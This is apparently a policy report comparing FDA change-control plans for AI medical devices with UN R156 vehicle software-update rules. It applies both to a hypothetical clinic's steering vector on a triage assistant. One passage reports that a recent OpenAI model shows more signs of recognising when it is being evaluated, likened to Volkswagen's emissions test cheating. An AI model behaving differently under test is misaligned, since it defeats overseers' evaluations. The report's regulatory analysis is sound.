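In another version of the FDA's example, retraining doesn't change false alarms or sensitivity, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. Prediction might be more useful to doctors than fewer false alarms, but the plan has no method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

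*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan to Fibresolve. This software analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if that information is missing. Some of the authors work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

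Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. These differences are too small to show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that it be no more than 10 percentage points worse. The lower confidence limits for the differences were −1.2 points for sensitivity and −0.5 for specificity, so version 2 passed easily.

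The margin was generous for a device that originally detected only 41% of cases. The confidence intervals were so wide that a version that missed four more patients than version 1 could probably have passed too. As a second safeguard, the plan required version 2 to meet the targets for overall sensitivity and specificity set for the original device. A clinic writing similar tests for a language model would need both kinds of limit, one relative to the old version and one absolute.

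Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair. But the data came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the result gives little evidence of how well either version works on patients and scanners in 2026.

### Changes that a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients a device is for, are too hard to assess in advance.

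| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software directly to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining for higher sensitivity, and supporting more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |
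| Imaging system used with a drug to find possible cancers | Faster detection without sensitivity or specificity falling below a set level | Use with a new patient population or a different dose of the drug |

In the X-ray example, the manufacturer retrains the model on the same images, and the model detects collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer must still make a new submission, because detecting collapsed lungs is a new function that the plan did not include.

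The skin-lesion example is relevant to any assistant that talks to patients. Doctors can check the software's analysis against their own examination, but patients might rely on the software to decide whether to see a dermatologist. The FDA considers patient use a source of many new risks, even if the software is equally accurate for both groups.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement. A manufacturer could not write "switch to a better language model when one appears" in its plan and expect the FDA to accept whichever model the manufacturer later chose.

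### Labels, records and failed tests

If a device has a plan, its labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe the change, summarise the device's current performance and explain how users will learn about later versions. It should not describe planned changes as if they were already made, since a false statement on the label can make the device legally "misbranded". If the device must carry a unique identifier, a new version or model needs a new identifier.

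The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the required results. The manufacturer can leave out trade secrets.

The manufacturer gives the plan a title and version number, which the FDA quotes in its authorisation letter. The manufacturer must document every change within its quality system, the procedures it uses to control design and production. It also keeps the test results it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. The 2024 guidance cites a rule requiring manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. A new quality rule based on an international standard took effect on 2 February 2026, and the FDA considers its requirements substantially similar to the earlier ones.

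If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. It cannot lower the pass mark to fit the result, because changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

A change on the list also falls outside the plan if the company doesn't follow the planned method. In one of the FDA's examples, a company planned to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. Its protocol named a reference standard, which is the agreed way of establishing the right answer for each patient. The company could not use that standard, so it used another, and it now needs a new submission before it can release the update.

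A manufacturer that releases such a change anyway is deviating from its plan, which generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking an injunction. However, a manufacturer may always decide not to make a planned change, or may submit it for ordinary review.

### Hospitals that alter a device themselves

A plan allows the manufacturer, not its customers, to change the device. The FDA treats the plan as a characteristic of the device it authorised, and expects the manufacturer to make every change within its own quality system. A hospital that buys the device therefore cannot rely on the plan to make its own changes, even those on the manufacturer's list.

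FDA rules have a separate category, remanufacturer, for anyone whose work on a finished device significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. The definition depends on what the work does to the device, so it can apply to a hospital's own engineers as well as to an outside company. The FDA's 2024 guidance, *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, distinguishes remanufacturing from servicing, which keeps a device within the original manufacturer's specifications or returns it to them. Installing the manufacturer's own update is normally servicing, while rewriting the software so that it gives different advice would probably be remanufacturing.

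A remanufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties. It may have to register with the FDA, report injuries, run a quality system and make its own submission for the altered device.

Suppose the clinics operate in the United States and license a finished triage product that the FDA regulates as a device. They add a steering vector so that the product refuses fewer medication questions. The vector is meant to change the product's performance, and if the change is significant, the clinics are probably remanufacturers. The vendor's authorisation does not cover the altered product. The clinics could have their own plan, but only as part of their own submission. It would usually be easier to ask the vendor to add the change to its plan and carry it out.

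FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registration if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice. A doctor who adjusted a program for her own patients might qualify. A chain of clinics probably could not use the exemption for an AI assistant that answers patients at dozens of sites.

### One version for every site, or several

Hospitals often want to alter a device because their patients differ from those in the manufacturer's data, and a plan can allow for this. The FDA distinguishes global changes, which the manufacturer makes to every device on the market, from local changes, which vary by site or by patient. For a local change, the plan must specify which local conditions justify it, and the labelling should describe the version each site has.

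The ventilator software is the FDA's example of a local change. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model for patients with a particular disorder, for whom it previously had too little data. It tests the retrained model against patients' outcomes and harmful events, then installs it only at the sites where it applies. The hospital gets a version suited to its patients, but this is local adaptation rather than remanufacturing because the manufacturer still does the retraining and testing.

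Local versions are harder to test because each site has fewer patients. If a device's true sensitivity is 90%, measuring it to within 3 points takes about 385 patients who have the condition. A large network could collect these cases quickly, but a small hospital might need years. A manufacturer could pool data from similar sites, though the pooled result might hide a problem at one of them. Each local version also adds a set of results to monitor and a label to keep accurate.

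### How European device rules sort changes

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. A significant change to a device can require a new assessment. MDCG 2020-3, the best-known guidance on sorting software changes, treats a new operating system, a modified software architecture or a new diagnostic feature as significant. Bug fixes that pose no safety risk, security updates and changes to the screen's appearance are usually non-significant.

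*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that this guidance applies only to devices that remain on sale under certificates from the older EU rules. Manufacturers of newer devices manage changes mainly through their quality systems and their notified body. The guidance's categories are still a useful comparison. They sort changes largely by what the manufacturer alters, so they would be hard to apply to a steering vector.

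In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change-control plans to the medical device rules. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. They say manufacturers now often sell AI devices with a fixed model because each update could require another assessment. The European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026.

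In the EU, a health institution such as a hospital can make a device for its own use without a full conformity assessment, provided that no equivalent device is on the market and that it does not sell the device or transfer it to another legal entity. The clinics built their assistant themselves, so they could try to use this exemption. But if each clinic were a separate company, sharing the assistant might break the rule on transfers.

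The proposed reform would allow transfers that serve patient health, and would let an institution keep its device for ten years after an equivalent product appeared. Freyer and colleagues consider these conditions weak for software. Every medical device is meant to serve patient health, and a hospital could add one feature to its program and claim that nothing equivalent exists. They also worry that a commercial developer could supply software through hospitals and avoid an assessment of its own.

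### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency acknowledges a basic difficulty with testing them. Reviewers usually judge software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For these devices, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical". (RAPS is an association of regulatory professionals.)

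The FDA also considers changes that the device manufacturer did not choose. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists updates by the outside developer of the underlying model alongside the manufacturer's own updates and retraining. The FDA is considering responses that range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect, and lists change-control plans as one possible tool. Whether such plans can work for language models depends on how well people can specify and test changes to those models.

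Device manufacturers often know little about how another company trained the model they use. One proposal would let model developers file confidential information with the FDA, which could consult it when reviewing a device that used the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, reports that filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. This could help a company that builds on a hosted model, but only if the model's developer took part. The EU's amended Article 25 goes further by generally requiring a system's original provider to help a new provider.

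None of this is policy yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and that the FDA leaves open whether it would need new powers from Congress. The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They looked for four elements in the public documents. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the results:

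| Element | Share of the 43 plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures cover only public information. A plan with no published impact assessment may well have a confidential one that the FDA reviewed.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers the period to April 2026 and finds 34 radiology AI devices with plans. Their public documentation scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, with a range of 0 to 8. The study counts only 37 AI devices with plans across all fields of medicine, fewer than Dabek and colleagues found over a shorter period. Errors in official records may partly explain the difference. The FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match for nine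 of the 34 radiology devices.

Plans may become more common. Of the 34 radiology devices, 22 received clearance in 2025, after the FDA finalised its guidance. The agency has also refused a petition to exempt software that helps doctors detect disease from 510(k) review, so manufacturers of such software cannot count on avoiding submissions altogether. Dabek and colleagues think low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that companies with different levels of experience could obtain plans, but could not identify what was holding others back.

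### Arguments for and against advance approval

The main argument for plans is that leaving a device unchanged can also harm patients. A fixed model may gradually become less accurate as hospitals buy new equipment and treat different patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements. Advance approval also makes the tests more trustworthy, because a company that sets its pass mark before it has results cannot choose the mark to fit them.

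A plan does little to limit changes if its wording is vague. Manufacturers have an incentive to describe changes broadly, and a tired reviewer might approve a phrase like "optimise the algorithm". The FDA can ask for revisions, and it may refuse to authorise a device until the manufacturer withdraws an inadequate plan. These powers are a real safeguard, but outsiders cannot judge how well they work because more than a quarter of plans have at least one main element missing from the public record. Fuller public summaries would help, and most pass marks could probably be published without revealing how a model works.

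Drift is a more serious problem. A plan governs the manufacturer's changes to the device, but performance can decline even when nobody has changed anything. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. The FDA does ask manufacturers how they will monitor a device in use, what will prompt retraining and whether they can return the device to an earlier version. These are the right questions, but the radiology study found no continuous monitoring and no preset triggers for retraining in any public summary, so there is little evidence that manufacturers have committed to either.

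Plans may also rely on weak evidence about the original device. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, of which 60 were associated with 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. If the original device was poorly tested, showing that an update is no worse proves little. The recall figures cover AI devices in general, so they do not show that plans make this problem worse. A plan can add evidence, because the manufacturer normally has to collect new test data for each update. US law also limits how much a weak update can affect the clearance of other devices. A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as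 a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Freyer and colleagues also object that plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate much. They add that in the United States, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Covering only anticipated changes is a real limit, but removing it would defeat the plan's purpose, since nobody can agree in advance on a test for a change that nobody has thought of. For example, a plan written when the clinics launched their assistant would probably have left out the steering vector. The manufacturer can add such a change to its plan later, but the FDA will usually want to review the amended plan in a new submission.

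## Vehicles and the approval of software updates

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the European Union until a public authority has approved its design. In this procedure, called type approval, an approval authority certifies under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) that a type of vehicle, or a system or component of one, meets the technical requirements. A designated laboratory, called a technical service, carries out the tests. The manufacturer then issues a certificate with each vehicle it builds, confirming that the vehicle matches the approved type.

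This worked well when a car left the factory in its final form. A carmaker can now change how a car steers or brakes years after the sale by sending it new software, so the approval may no longer describe the car. UN Regulation 156 (R156) deals with this problem. It belongs to a system of shared vehicle rules run by the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Countries that apply a rule recognise each other's approvals under it. The EU has made R156 part of its type approval, but the United States does not take part in the system.

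The FDA approves particular changes in advance through change-control plans. Under R156, an authority instead certifies the manufacturer's procedures for handling any change, and reviews an individual update only if it affects a type approval.

### Certifying the update system

The original text, available in an unofficial copy as Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system. Despite the name, this is mainly a set of company procedures. They must enable the manufacturer to:

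- identify every version of the software, and the relevant hardware, in each approved system
- find the vehicles an update is meant for and check that it fits their last known configuration
- find other systems that depend on the one being updated
- decide whether the update affects an approved system, or adds or switches on a function that was absent at approval

An approval authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), a page from the UK's approval authority, the assessment is an audit that includes interviews and is very different from conventional vehicle testing. The authority can check the manufacturer again at any time and withdraw the certificate. The authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle of each type to confirm that the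 manufacturer has done what its documents describe. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

R156's definition of a software update includes a change to configuration parameters. Under a similar definition, the clinics would be updating their assistant whenever they changed the steering strength, even if they kept the same vector.

### Tying an approval to exact software

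A car may have dozens of approvals under different UN regulations, and one update may affect only some of them. R156 uses an identifier called an RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number) to link approvals to software. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software covered by a car's steering approval has a different identifier from the software covered by its emergency-braking approval.

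The manufacturer keeps an auditable register for each identifier. It lists the relevant software versions before and after every update, together with data for checking that nobody has altered the files, such as a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does). An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and compare the software in the car with the register.

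The identifier changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If an update does not affect the approval, the identifier stays the same and the manufacturer adds the new versions to the register. An inspector therefore needs both the identifier and the register. The clinics' adapter could likewise keep its name while its weights changed, but vLLM does not require the clinics to keep a register of which weights the name referred to.

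### One update to a steering function

Suppose a carmaker sells a car with lane-centring, which steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, covers this function. The carmaker has declared that the system will follow bends up to a sideways acceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared. Sideways acceleration depends on speed and the radius of the bend:

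a = v² / r

At 100 km/h, the system can therefore follow bends with a radius as small as about 386 metres. Drivers complain that it disengages too early. The engineers raise the limit to 2.5 metres per second squared, which reduces the minimum radius to about 309 metres, and plan to send the change over the air (wirelessly).

The carmaker lists the cars that should get the update and checks their last known hardware and software. It leaves out some cars because their older cameras cannot capture the road far enough round the tighter bend. It also checks systems that depend on the steering software, such as stability control.

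R156 directs the manufacturer to consider whether entries in the approval documents need to change, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether the changed function affects the approval. The update affects the steering approval because the declared limit is in the approval documents and the technical service tested the car at 2.0.

The carmaker applies to the authority for an extension of its steering approval. UN regulations generally let the authority either accept that the earlier approval still covers the change or ask the technical service for a further test report. Here it would probably ask for a test in tighter bends. A large enough change could require a new approval. Once the authority agrees, the carmaker assigns a new identifier.

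| Register entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering identifier | S-014 | S-015 |
| Camera software | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Steering controller software | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Declared sideways acceleration | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

Before an update is installed, the carmaker must be able to tell the driver what it is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. The car must have enough power to finish the update or recover from a failed one. If installing the update while the car is moving could be unsafe, the carmaker must make sure nobody can drive the car during installation. After a failed update, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. If a camera needs recalibrating afterwards, the update can go ahead only if a skilled person is present or controls the process.

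Suppose the engineers only fix a fault that makes the camera misread worn lane markings. The declared limit stays at 2.0 and the old tests still cover the car, so the carmaker can send out the fix without asking the authority. It must still test the fix and record why it made the change, what it might affect and whether it sought approval.

The manufacturer therefore decides which updates the authority sees. A deployer has similar discretion under the AI Act when it decides whether its own modification is substantial. But the manufacturer must decide using procedures the authority has audited, and must keep a record the authority can check later.

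An extended approval may not be enough for a carmaker to update cars already on the road, because national registration laws apply to those cars. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise these laws so that updates affecting an approval could be installed on registered vehicles.

### The 01 series and the work of 2026

The Forum adopted a revised version of R156, called the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN vehicle papers, 42 parties voted for it and none against. On 4 June 2026 it became binding on the countries that apply R156 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026).

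The main change is that the 01 series makes the RXSWIN identifier mandatory, whereas the original text set rules for vehicle types that used one. According to a working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, manufacturers that update registered vehicles must assign an identifier for every approval they assess in the process, unless they plan no software updates for the system that approval covers.

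Most UN regulations on individual systems don't yet have matching provisions. One proposal would add them to the rules on steering, braking and driver assistance, among others. It would also let a manufacturer keep extending an approval for cars already on the road after it stops building the model, since it might find a dangerous fault in a ten-year-old car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted the value of adding identifiers to every regulation and warned that R156 and the other regulations could refer to each other in a circle.

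According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked in September 2026 whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval could see the manufacturer's register. If they cannot, an inspector in another country could read a car's identifier but not look up what it covers. The group's draft work plan, which runs to November 2029, still includes updates after registration, the problem Zastrow raised in 2021.

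Another dispute concerns who should issue the certificates. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. It proposed that the same authority do both. Industry groups objected that a manufacturer using several authorities would then need several certificates for the same system. The working group had not reached a consensus by September.

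The Forum was also due to consider a revised interpretation document for R156 in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes the document as non-mandatory guidance on how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance, updated to match the 01 series.

### When a second company changes the vehicle

Many vans and trucks pass through more than one company. For example, one manufacturer builds a van and another turns it into an ambulance or a camper. This is the closest vehicle equivalent to a deployer changing another firm's AI product. EU law handles it through multi-stage type approval, which covers incomplete vehicles that a second company finishes and complete vehicles that another manufacturer later converts.

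Suppose a company converts a van with lane-centring into an ambulance.

| Stage | Who holds or must obtain the approval | What that company answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The first manufacturer builds the van | First manufacturer | The van as it left the factory, including lane-centring |
| The converter adds a stretcher, cabinets and sirens | Converter, for the converted vehicle | The systems and components it added |
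| The converter also alters lane-centring to suit the heavier vehicle | Converter | The altered lane-centring as well |

The first manufacturer remains responsible for the parts the converter does not change. Before approving the final stage, the authority must check that the completed vehicle type meets all the requirements that apply at that time, partly by reviewing the documents from earlier stages.

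The first manufacturer must also tell the converter about changes that may affect the approvals. It must do so as soon as the authority has extended the whole-vehicle approval, and no later than the start of production of the incomplete vehicle. This duty is more specific than the AI Act's duty to cooperate, but it deals with changes before production and does not clearly cover software that the first manufacturer sends to ambulances already in service. R156 requires a check against each vehicle's last known configuration, but the first manufacturer may know only the configuration of the van it sold. OICA and CLCCR, which represents trailer and body builders, have submitted papers on how R156 should work for converted vehicles. In the EU, R156 will not apply to new completed vehicles until 7 July 2029, three years after it began to apply to new complete ones.

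The law also treats an importer or distributor as a manufacturer if it modifies a vehicle so that the vehicle "may no longer comply" with the requirements. As under Recital 128 of the AI Act, a possible effect on compliance is enough. But the rule covers companies in the supply chain, so an ambulance service that altered its own vehicles would normally fall under national rules.

The most detailed recent work on modified vehicles concerns UN Regulation 155, the companion rule on cybersecurity. In September 2026 a UN working party adopted guidance that calls for a new approval when a conversion could affect cybersecurity, unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original approval remains valid. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) lists the expected evidence, including what the new parts do, how they connect to the original vehicle and why their risk is negligible. The Forum will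 consider the guidance in March 2027.

This puts the burden of proof on the company making the change, so the company gains nothing by skipping the tests. Under a similar rule, before using their steering vector with patients, the clinics would have to show that it left the original safety assessment valid.

In August 2026, the UK proposed separate approval for some added electronic components, limited to those that connect only to the power supply or read data through an approved interface. An earlier British paper put devices that control vehicle functions in a stricter group, and invasive modifications in another. By this logic, a program that only logs the clinics' conversations would be easy to approve, while a steering vector would be harder because it changes the model's computation.

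Dividing responsibility by component works less well for a language model than for a vehicle. An ambulance converter can usually identify what it added. The clinics can too, since their vector is a separate file, but that vector may change dozens of behaviours besides refusals, and the vendor could reasonably deny responsibility for any of them.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify under 49 U.S.C. 30115 that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they do not need an authority to approve the vehicle's safety before they sell it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, tests some vehicles after they go on sale and investigates defects. If a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it free of charge. A defect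 can require a recall even if no standard covers the faulty part.

A carmaker can send a software update without NHTSA's approval, provided that the update doesn't take the vehicle out of compliance. If the update fixes a safety defect, the carmaker has to file a recall report, even though no owner needs to visit a garage.

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency came to believe that the controls on Autosteer, the lane-centring part of Autopilot, might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed recall 23V-838 in December 2023, covering about two million cars. The company updated the cars' software to add more prominent alerts and extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed the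 checks could temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Under US rules for vehicles built in stages, the company that completes a vehicle certifies it. A company that alters a certified vehicle before its first sale to a user also certifies it, unless the changes are minor. The manufacturer of an incomplete vehicle must supply a document with a statement for each safety standard. The manufacturer can state that the finished vehicle will comply if nobody alters certain parts, that it will comply if the next company meets certain conditions, or that the manufacturer makes no promise because compliance depends on the later work. A model developer could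 give deployers a similar document, for example one stating that its jailbreak test results hold only without activation steering.

### The ban on disabling safety equipment

After a vehicle's first sale, the main limit on modifying it is 49 U.S.C. 30122, which forbids certain businesses to knowingly "make inoperative" any device or design element installed to comply with a federal safety standard. NHTSA has interpreted this to include degrading the equipment's performance as well as disconnecting it. The ban does not apply if the business reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is disabled, except for testing during a repair.

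The ban applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and vehicle repair businesses, but not to individual owners working on their own cars. A garage that switched off a customer's stability control would break federal law, but the customer could do the same thing at home without breaking that law, though state law might forbid it.

The ban also leaves out equipment that no federal standard requires, such as lane-centring. A garage could therefore replace a car's lane-centring software without breaking the ban, as long as the new software left required equipment, such as stability control, working.

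NHTSA allows exceptions for businesses that alter certain safety equipment so that a person with a disability can drive or ride in a vehicle. Its rules specify which requirements the business may set aside. The business must identify itself to NHTSA, label the vehicle and give the customer a list of the standards that the vehicle may no longer meet. This is a useful precedent for the clinics, whose vector is also meant to help people whom a product serves badly. The clinics' equivalent would be a notice to patients or staff listing which of the vendor's safety tests no longer applied.

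If a ban on disabling safeguards followed the American model, which exempts vehicle owners, its effect on the clinics would depend on how it classified them. The clinics resemble owners because they run the assistant themselves, but they also serve the public, as a rental company does. Exempting owners makes some sense for private cars, even though other road users also bear the risk, but much less for a deployer whose product advises thousands of patients.

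### Aftermarket driving software

NHTSA said in a 2016 enforcement bulletin that it considers software to be motor vehicle equipment, including software that a company other than the carmaker sells for a car after its purchase. A supplier of driving software may therefore have to recall a defective product even if it has never built a car.

In 2016 the start-up comma.ai planned to sell a device, the comma one, that would take over steering and speed control in some existing cars. That October NHTSA ordered the company to provide information about the product's safety and urged it to delay sales until it could ensure the device was safe. George Hotz, the company's founder, cancelled the product the next day. About a month later, comma.ai released its driving software, openpilot, as free open-source code. It later sold hardware on which buyers could install the software themselves.

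The order did not declare the device illegal, and NHTSA never ruled on whether it complied with the law. Publishing the code made enforcement harder, because the person installing it was now often the car's owner, and the ban on disabling safety equipment does not cover owners. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, because a regulator can write to a company that sells a modified model but not to everyone who downloads a steering vector.

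NHTSA acted more firmly in 2018 against the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that drivers attached to a Tesla's steering wheel to simulate their hands on it. The agency ordered the seller to stop selling it in the United States. The device changed no software, but it disabled a safeguard as effectively as new code could have. Its purpose was clear from its design, whereas the purpose of a steering vector rarely is.

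### How well the two systems work

Before R156 existed, European authorities gave type approval to millions of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and US regulators made the cheating public the following year. The case shows that an approval means little if a product behaves differently under test. It doesn't show that self-certification works better, because the United States also requires advance approval for emissions.

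The EU responded to the scandal with a 2018 regulation that bans vehicles designed to perform differently in tests and not comply in normal use. It also requires the European Commission to carry out its own checks on vehicles, and lets market surveillance authorities demand access to software and algorithms. Language models can have a similar problem, since OpenAI has found that a recent model shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated. Deployers should therefore test ordinary use as well as recognisable safety questions.

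R156 is too new to judge by its results. In the EU, it began to apply to some new vehicle types in July 2022 and to new complete vehicles in general only in July 2026. Audits can show that a manufacturer has good procedures, but they are weak evidence that those procedures catch dangerous updates.

In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that owners had only about two-thirds of recalled vehicles repaired. Over-the-air updates can reach a much larger share because they don't depend on owners visiting a dealer. But the Tesla recall shows that reaching nearly every car quickly is of little use if the fix is inadequate. That recall also still came 28 months after the investigation began.

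The US has more than twice as many road deaths per person as the EU, but this does not show which system is better, because Americans also drive more and have different roads, vehicles and drink-driving rules.

### Whether approval delays safety fixes

Critics of type approval argue, with some justification, that it can leave people driving dangerous cars while an authority reviews the repair. A carmaker may have a fix within days of finding a fault, but R156's provisions on extending an approval set no deadline for the authority. Approval can also discourage small improvements. If raising the lane-centring limit requires a new test, the carmaker may hold the change for next year's model.

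Most fixes should not need an extension. Correcting the camera fault in the earlier example restores the performance that the authority approved, so the carmaker can send the correction as soon as it finishes its own tests. The authority can also accept a change without asking for new tests. EU law requires a manufacturer to take corrective measures immediately when a vehicle does not conform to the rules, which gives both the carmaker and the authority a reason to act quickly.

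This answer is weaker when a fix changes the approved function itself. Tesla's 2023 remedy changed the warnings and the conditions for using Autosteer, so a comparable update in Europe might well have needed an extension. Even a two-month review would have been short compared with the 28 months that NHTSA's process took, and a reviewer might have noticed that drivers could reverse part of the remedy. But the review would have added to the time a European authority needed to establish that the original system was unsafe.

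An emergency route would reduce the conflict by letting a manufacturer immediately switch off a dangerous function or return to the last approved version, then seek approval for anything new. The clinics could likewise remove a harmful steering vector at once, because doing so would restore an assistant they had already tested. If they instead added a second vector to counteract the first, they would need to test that change before patients used the assistant.

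## A change plan for steering vectors and adapters

Regulators of medical devices and cars have already dealt with many of the questions that the clinics' triage assistant raises. The table compares the US rules for AI medical devices with the UN rules for vehicle software.

| | AI medical device with a change-control plan | Vehicle software under R156 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may make a change | The manufacturer, within its own quality system | The manufacturer. A converter needs approval for what it alters |
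| What the authority approves | A list of changes and the tests for each | The company's update procedures, and any update that affects a type approval |
| What the manufacturer tests | The new version against the original and the latest version, using pass marks set beforehand | Whether the update fits the target vehicles, disturbs other systems or makes old test results out of date |
| What it records | The plan's version, every change and the test results | Software versions before and after each update, linked to an identifier in the vehicle |
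| What happens on failure | The manufacturer does not release the version. If it departs from the plan, the FDA can seize devices | The vehicle returns to its previous software or a safe state. The authority can withdraw the company's certificate |

The last row covers two kinds of failure. A device update fails when it misses a pass mark before release, while R156 deals with installations that go wrong in the vehicle. The clinics need to prepare for both, because a vector may fail its tests or pass them and then harm patients.

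The FDA's approach is the better model for testing, since it compares a product's behaviour before and after a change, while R156 is the better model for records. R156 covers updates installed by cable in a workshop as well as wireless ones, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. Neither regime gives customers much of a role. Under R156, the manufacturer must approve any software change before anyone implements it, according to Haldex's *What is R156*.

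### Purpose, maker and stability

Both regimes assume that a product has a stated purpose, that a known company makes it, and that it stays the same between updates. A general-purpose language model fits none of these assumptions well.

The FDA can judge feeding-tube software because its purpose is known. A base model has no comparable purpose. The same weights may run a recipe site, a tax helper and a triage desk, and a vector that is harmless in one may be dangerous in another, so the developer cannot write a complete change plan for the model. The clinics can write one for their assistant because its purpose is triage. But patients will still ask it about other things and, unlike feeding-tube software, it may respond. The clinics must therefore either test its behaviour outside triage or use a filter to block that behaviour.

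The second assumption fails because several companies may shape one assistant. A developer trains the model, a contractor trains the adapter, and the clinics write the prompt and choose the steering strength. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company modifying someone else's model may know too little about it to find the risks, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. They describe a solution from aviation, where a company that wants to fit new wingtips to another manufacturer's certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental type certificate covering both the wingtips and their effect on the whole aircraft.

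Aviation shows that the law can make a modifier responsible without treating it as the original manufacturer. But the aircraft already has a certificate backed by design data and tests, while the clinics' base model has nothing similar. Aviation authorities also deal with far fewer modifiers. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face website alone hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

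Stability is the hardest assumption to preserve, because the serving software can switch a vector or an adapter on for one request and off for the next. Two patients who ask the same question in the same minute may get answers from different configurations. Four steering strengths, an optional adapter and three system prompts already give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations. If staff can choose any strength, the number of configurations has no limit.

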